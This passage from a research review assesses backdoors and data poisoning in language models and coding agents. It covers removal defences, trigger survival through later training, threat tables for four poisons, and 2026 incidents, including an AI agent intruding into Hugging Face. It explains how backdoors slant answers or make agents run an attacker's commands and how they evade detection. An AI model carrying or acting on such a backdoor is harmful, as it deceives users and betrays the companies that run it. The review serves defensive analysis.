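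The method may not work on triggers of a different form. When a row of ten owl emojis replaced the three-word trigger for positive tone, learning to ignore the French trigger had little effect on that backdoor. Bouger and colleagues attribute this to the pair they chose, so the test is inconclusive. They did not test names or topics as triggers. The behavior a backdoor produces also matters. The backdoors that resisted removal were the ones that produced a fixed sentence, and an agent backdoor that always issues the attacker's download command may be more like those than like a backdoor that changes the language.

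To explain why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each component of the network shifted when the model learned to ignore a trigger. They then compared two removals, i and j, by adding up the differences over all components:

distance(i, j) = Σ |d_i − d_j|

Here d is a component's average shift on inputs containing the trigger of interest. Less of the backdoor remained when the distance between an indirect removal and the backdoor's own removal was smaller, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. Both quantities change as training continues, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. A defender also can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires its trigger.

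Deleting parts of the network is a cruder way to remove a backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the success of refusal backdoors fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to separate from general ability. When 90% of the network was removed, their success rose to between 61% and 81%. However, the models then scored no better than chance on MMLU, and a judge may have rated broken text as negative.

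### Defenses against biased answers

Das and colleagues compared defenses against backdoors that slant a model's answers, some triggered by specific words and others by topics. Most of the trigger words were ordinary ones, such as "truck" and "honestly", so comparing the two types shows how defenses handle exact wording versus meaning, not how they handle rare versus common triggers.

They tested two defenses, CROW and CleanGen. CROW trains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer, because backdoors tend to cause sudden jumps. CleanGen compares the suspect model's next-token probabilities with those of a trusted model. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces that token with one from the trusted model.

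The table shows average results for hostile backdoors in Llama 2 7B, using the plain version of each attack. A judge model rated negativity from 0 to 1. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13 for negativity and 46% on MMLU.

| Attack | Trigger | Negativity, no defense | With CROW | With CleanGen | MMLU with CROW | MMLU with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite backdoor | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 40% | 46% |
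| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% | 45% |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 40% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 32% | 47% |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 29% | 46% |

CROW failed completely against Yan and colleagues' virtual prompt injection. When all the training data was poisoned, CROW raised the negativity of answers about OpenAI from 0.49 to 0.58. But it removed the topic backdoor planted by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so a semantic trigger alone doesn't protect a backdoor from this defense. The GPT-4 answers used in virtual prompt injection may have made its backdoor stronger.

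The damage to general ability was greatest for two of the topic attacks. An MMLU score of 29% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the DPO attack had already lowered the score to 36% before CROW. Das and colleagues had predicted that removing semantic backdoors would damage general ability more, because these backdoors might involve more of the network. Virtual prompt injection doesn't fit that prediction, since the model still scored 40% after CROW, the same as with the composite backdoor.

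CleanGen worked against every attack with almost no loss of ability, but the defender must run two models at once, which doubles the computation. The trusted model was also an ideal reference, because it was the same Llama 2 model before poisoning. A developer with only a weaker or less similar trusted model might get worse results.

### Whether laboratory backdoors are realistic

Laboratory backdoors may be easier to notice than real ones. Hughes and colleagues argue in their post that quick fine-tuning leaves models so odd that nobody would deploy them. Their poisoned models scored between 7.5 points lower and 10 points higher than clean fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Most of the ToxScreen models had 10% poison in their fine-tuning data. A few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining corpus would probably leave a much fainter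 trace, especially after later training.

But the same crudeness can make a trigger harder to identify. The Qwen trigger ranked 345th, among hundreds of other tokens that also made the model comply. A working trigger would stand out more in a model that otherwise refused reliably.

Unlike someone who only contributes text, laboratory attackers can also freeze layers, rearrange hidden units or penalize a detector's score during training. Even with full control, hiding a backdoor can make it less reliable. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match a clean model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, and the refusal backdoors then worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this disguise. Disguised backdoors that made answers negative did much better, working about 68% of the time when the researchers excluded the largest model, which the training had damaged.

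When an outsider plants the poison, a bigger obstacle is the lack of a clean model for comparison. Khilar's method, CleanGen and the methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all need one. If the poison entered during pretraining, the base model contains it too, so subtracting its weights could also remove the evidence of the poison.

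## Four poisons assessed as practical threats

This section uses the quantities from the earlier sections to assess four poisons, two triggered by rare strings and two by natural triggers. In the tables, "measured" figures come from experiments, usually on models far smaller than commercial ones. "Assumed" figures are guesses that assessors should replace with figures for their own pipelines.

### A string that an attacker types to remove a chatbot's refusals

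| Entry | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the trigger | The attacker, by typing it | Part of the design |
| Activation rate | Practically zero among other users; the attacker can use it at will | Assumed |
| Contradicting examples | None with the string, but thousands of refusals without it | Assumed |
| Survival | Near zero after clean preference training; 26–75% for long triggers after heavy retraining on refusals | Measured by Sanderson and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues |
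| Chance of detection | Low for testers who can only send prompts, higher for those who have the weights | Partly measured |
| Harm per firing | One answer that the model should have refused | Assumed |
| Access needed | The fine-tuning data or the human feedback | Measured |

In the results with higher survival, the attack success rate was still 25% to 72%, but Cao and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning. An attacker who could only contribute training examples would probably have a success rate closer to zero.

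Even a backdoor that survives has to compete with ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They require no access to training data, so the backdoor helps only with requests for which they fail. If a jailbreak works with probability j, the backdoor works with probability s, and the two are independent, then

gain from the backdoor = (1 − j) · s

At the highest measured s, 72%, the backdoor adds at most 7 percentage points if jailbreaks work on 90% of the attacker's requests, and up to 71 if they work on only 1%. The severity of the threat therefore depends mostly on j, the jailbreak success rate, which has nothing to do with the poison. The backdoor is a minor threat to a chatbot that people can already jailbreak, and it becomes more serious as the developer makes jailbreaking harder.

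The formula may overstate the backdoor's value to an attacker, because poisoning can also raise j for everyone, as it did in Hughes and colleagues' models. That might draw attention to the model. If the developer runs a separate model that screens answers, the attacker must get past that too. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the refusals out of their own copy.

The string's one advantage is secrecy. Developers can read about a public jailbreak and train against it, but only the attacker knows the string.

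### A string planted on web pages that an agent reads

| Entry | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the trigger | The attacker, by placing it on a page | Part of the design |
| Activation rate | The number of tasks in which the target's agents read that page | Unknown until the attacker picks a page |
| Contradicting examples | None | Assumed |
| Survival | About 80% from SFT onward, leaving 0.2–4.0% success in single attempts | Measured by Hu and colleagues with 4 billion parameters |
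| Chance of detection | Fairly high if the developer searches for strings absent from trusted text | Assumed |
| Harm per firing | The attacker's program runs with the agent's permissions | Part of the design |
| Access needed | About 500,000 documents in the pretraining data, plus a page that the agent reads | Measured for the documents |

At the average success rate of 1.8%, the attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after the agent has encountered the string in about 38 different tasks. Across the measured range of success rates, that number runs from 17 to about 350. Hu and colleagues made a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, and its success rate implies nearly 1,000 tasks. The true numbers could be higher for a particular company, because its tasks resemble one another and the backdoor worked only on some kinds of task.

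An attacker who can put a string on a page can also put instructions there, a technique called prompt injection that requires no poisoning. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in which code repositories that looked clean exposed Claude Code, a coding agent, to prompt injection. The risks included theft of credentials and remote control of the computer by an outsider. A trigger's main advantage over prompt injection is that it contains no instruction for a filter to detect, though a filter for strange characters would still catch the row of periods.

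Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it, which may destroy the poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from two poisons that used unnatural text, but preserved the meaning of about two thirds of planted claims about products. They did not test prose that explains what a strange string does, which Hu and colleagues' documents contain, and a rewriting model might keep that explanation.

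For now, this poison is a poor choice for most outsiders. That assessment depends on how often a small dose succeeds in a large model. If a few thousand poisoned documents made the attack succeed 10% of the time in a commercial model, the attacker would need only about seven tasks for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### A slant about a politician or a brand

In this section, the trigger comes from ordinary users. The estimates are for the hypothetical assistant, which receives 1 billion requests a day and is later trained on 1 million examples.

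| Entry | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the trigger | Anyone who asks about the subject | Part of the design |
| Activation rate | 0.1%, or 1 million requests a day | Assumed; two topics that Liang and colleagues counted made up 0.09% and 0.24% of a public set of prompts |
| Contradicting examples | 100, a tenth of the 1,000 later examples that mention the subject | Assumed |
| Survival, poison in the SFT data | 11–61% | Calculated, with K between 45 and 200 |
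| Survival, poison in web text | 0–21% | Measured by Graf and colleagues with 1.3 billion parameters |
| Chance of detection | High for a large slant if someone audits the topic, low for a small one | Calculated |
| Harm per firing | One reader in 10,000 changes their mind | Assumed |
| Access needed | Comments on web pages, or a public dataset that the developer adopts | Measured for comments |

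If the SFT poison starts with the 40% success rate that Yan and colleagues measured for Joe Biden, later training reduces it to between 4% and 24%. The model would then give 43,000 to 243,000 slanted answers a day, which would change the minds of about 4 to 24 people.

The figure for web text comes from an experiment by Graf and colleagues, who planted preferences for Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and checked how often each model gave a higher probability to answers favoring the planted brand. Strictly speaking, these poisons have no trigger, but the test is close to this case.

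When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model favored the planted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning cut this difference to 2.6 points. With a hundredth as much poison, fine-tuning cut the difference from 11.2 points to 2.3, so the larger dose had almost no lasting advantage. Poison written without conversational labels left no measurable effect in that model. If 2.6 points meant that 2.6% of answers changed, the assistant would give 26,000 slanted answers a day. But a difference that small could be noise, since each brand pair had only 20 test comparisons.

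Fine-tuning removed more of the preference in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest about 14%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in their agents. The result is also hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that product preferences lasted through SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Nobody has explained why these results differ.

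The number of contradicting examples alone could change the verdict. If all 1,000 later examples that mention the politician contradicted the slant, there would be at most about 2,700 slanted answers a day, even at the higher value of K.

Small slants are hard to find. To have an 80% chance of catching a rise in negative answers from 10% to 12.6%, the topic audit described earlier would need about 900 questions per topic instead of 100, and it would wrongly flag 5% of clean topics.

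### Attempts to seed the web for chatbots

Propagandists already seem to be trying a version of the web-text attack. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported on research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard says that Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, spreads false claims to influence chatbots more than human readers. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers.

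*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that figure. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots several times and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and about 8% cited a Pravda site, with some answers doing both. Nearly all the citations were in answers to questions about obscure details. The paper attributes these answers to "data voids", subjects on which little reliable text exists. It also criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

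Neither study can show whether the network reached training data, because the chatbots could search the web while answering. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked at training data more directly. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from them, because the training data for the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023.

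DFRLab's tests of older material gave mixed results. Given the first sentence of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl did not capture the text of a Chinese operation's sites because that text loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which its crawler does not do.

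DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result shows that propaganda can get into a model, but completing an article from its first sentence is different from slanting answers to ordinary questions. DFRLab's claim that only a full retraining can fix the problem is probably too pessimistic, even if the text itself remains in the model, because Graf and colleagues' fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference's effect.

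A propagandist can also influence an assistant without touching its training data. Microsoft warns that inserting false "facts" into an assistant's memory of a user can influence its later answers to that user. This attack reaches far fewer people than a poisoned model would.

### A command that a company's name sets off

The last case is the coding agent that runs an attacker's program when a file path contains the name of the targeted company.

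| Entry | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the trigger | The company's own machines and staff | Part of the design |
| Activation rate | 5 setup requests a day at the company, practically none elsewhere | Assumed |
| Contradicting examples | Almost none | Assumed; nobody has counted |
| Survival | About 100% from SFT onward, leaving 37–62% success in single attempts | Measured by Hu and colleagues with 4 billion parameters |
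| Chance of detection | Low in the data and in chat tests, high if someone checks the agent's commands | Assumed |
| Harm per firing | The attacker's program runs with the agent's permissions | Part of the design |
| Access needed | About 500,000 web documents, or a fine-tuning dataset or published model that the company's supplier uses | Measured for the documents only |

At these rates, the attacker would have a 90% to 99% chance of at least one success on the first day if the five attempts were independent. But these rates come from a dose of about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the rare string's dose to a tenth, its chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts fell from 20% to 0.8%, and the company path might weaken as sharply. The outcome could therefore be anywhere from a small threat to near certainty, depending on how many poisoned documents the path needs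 in a large model.

An attacker may need far fewer examples at a later stage of training. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) examine this route for Microsoft and warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a 2025 experiment in which about 20 poisoned examples out of 450,000 planted a working backdoor in a code model. AISLE adds that one compromised repository in a training set can be enough.

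The attacker could also publish a finished model. In Zhang and Pei's scenario, the attacker advertises it as a specialist tool for one profession, so the people most likely to install it are also the most likely to use the trigger words.

This attack is easier to stop when the agent acts than during training. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, because the agent has to issue the same command whatever the trigger is. The attacker can replace the program that the command downloads at any time, so one harmless download doesn't prove that the address will stay safe.

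### Why a count of firings misleads

The politician's backdoor fires up to 243,000 times a day, while the company's fires two or three times. Suppose a slanted answer does one cent of damage and a stolen credential costs the company $1 million. One theft then does as much damage as 100 million slanted answers. The politician's backdoor would take more than a year to produce that many at its highest estimated rate, and over ten years at 26,000 a day.

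For theft, the chance of at least one success matters more than the expected number of successes. The string on web pages is expected to fire 0.7 times over 38 tasks, which gives the attacker even odds of succeeding at least once.

A monitor that looks at one answer at a time would also do much more against malicious commands than against a slant. Suppose it stops each malicious command with probability d, and the company shuts the agent down the first time this happens. The attacker succeeds only if the first firing gets through, which has probability 1 − d. If the monitor catches 90% of such commands, the attacker has a 10% chance of success, however often the trigger appears. A single unkind answer about a politician doesn't show that the model is slanted, so the harm keeps growing until someone compares many answers.

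The price of one cent doesn't account for close elections, though, where a small shift in opinion could matter far more than you would expect from the number of readers. No calculation of average harm per answer would capture that.

### What attackers have done so far

Several real attacks on AI developers' tools in 2026 had the same goal as the fourth case, but the attackers compromised software instead of training data. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole login credentials for Azure and GitHub services as soon as Python started. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyzes an extension that gave attackers lasting remote access. Here, "backdoor" has its older meaning of a hidden way into a computer.

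An incident in June came closer to hijacking an agent. According to the security company StepSecurity, an attacker used a contributor's account to add configuration files to a Microsoft repository. The files ran code when a developer opened the repository's folder in an AI coding tool or editor. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories.

Researchers have also found model files on public hubs that run malicious code when loaded (*Model-as-a-Trojan*, 2026). Safer file formats and scanners now address that problem, but not how a model behaves once it is running. *Model-as-a-Trojan* demonstrates an attack that exploits this gap by using an agent's weights to make it leak data.

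*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Microsoft's Lazarus technique, which plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. In one example, a change of date set off the attacker's command. The attacker must be able to modify the stored weights, and Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. Reliable detection still requires the original weights for comparison.

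These incidents give attackers a reason not to bother with poisoning, since a stolen password for a software publishing account gets them credentials within hours. But the same kind of access could let them replace a dataset or a checkpoint. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's public models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how it got in and moved between internal systems. An intruder with permission to change files there could poison many developers' models without posting any web comments.

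The lack of poisoning among these incidents is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A package that steals passwords leaves traces on every machine that installs it, but a poisoned model behaves normally until its trigger appears.

### Which of these threats are realistic

Hughes and colleagues think that much of the research studies the wrong attack. It usually assumes that a very specific phrase triggers a very specific behavior, and they say this doesn't account for models' growing awareness of their situation. Presumably they mean that a capable model could recognize that it is working at a certain company, or that nobody is testing it, and so wouldn't need a trigger phrase.

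The first two cases support their doubts for a different reason. Attackers who can supply a string usually have an easier option. But fixed triggers still make sense for someone who can edit the weights. The date in the Lazarus example is simple and reliable, and the attacker doesn't have to supply it.

Hu and colleagues regard ordinary strings as the greater danger, partly because a defender can't delete file paths from requests without making the agent less useful. They tested the two triggers in different kinds of task, which weakens their evidence for this ranking. A company's name is also still a fixed string, and they acknowledge they haven't shown that triggers requiring more than string matching would last equally well.

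AISLE describes triggers of that kind, such as which codebase a file comes from. AI News reports that the developers of Microsoft's trigger-recovery method acknowledge these may be harder to find. They may also be harder for an attacker to keep in the model, since the future-event triggers described earlier were easier to remove than simple ones. Hughes and colleagues consider these triggers the most realistic, but there is the least evidence that they survive later training.

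Sources also disagree about whether poison reaches carefully selected data at all. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, calls poisoning web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". *LLMs grooming or data voids?* finds little sign that propagandists have succeeded in doing it. DFRLab failed to recover Reliable Russian News, which also shows that a page can be in Common Crawl without leaving a recognizable trace in a model.

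Graf and colleagues' results partly support each side. The filters that discarded 94.5% of the poisoned comments also discarded 92.8% of ordinary ones, because they measure a page's quality rather than detect malicious comments. An attacker could reach 0.13% of pages through comments, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Graf and colleagues add that developers who publish their filters let attackers test poison against them in advance, and that languages with less text online may be easier to saturate.

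Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as "usually privately curated and safe". Minnich and colleagues' warning about poisoned datasets applies to developers for whom that isn't true. A company can largely ignore the easier route in the fourth case if its own staff write and check all its fine-tuning examples, but not if it downloads public conversations, coding examples or another developer's checkpoint.
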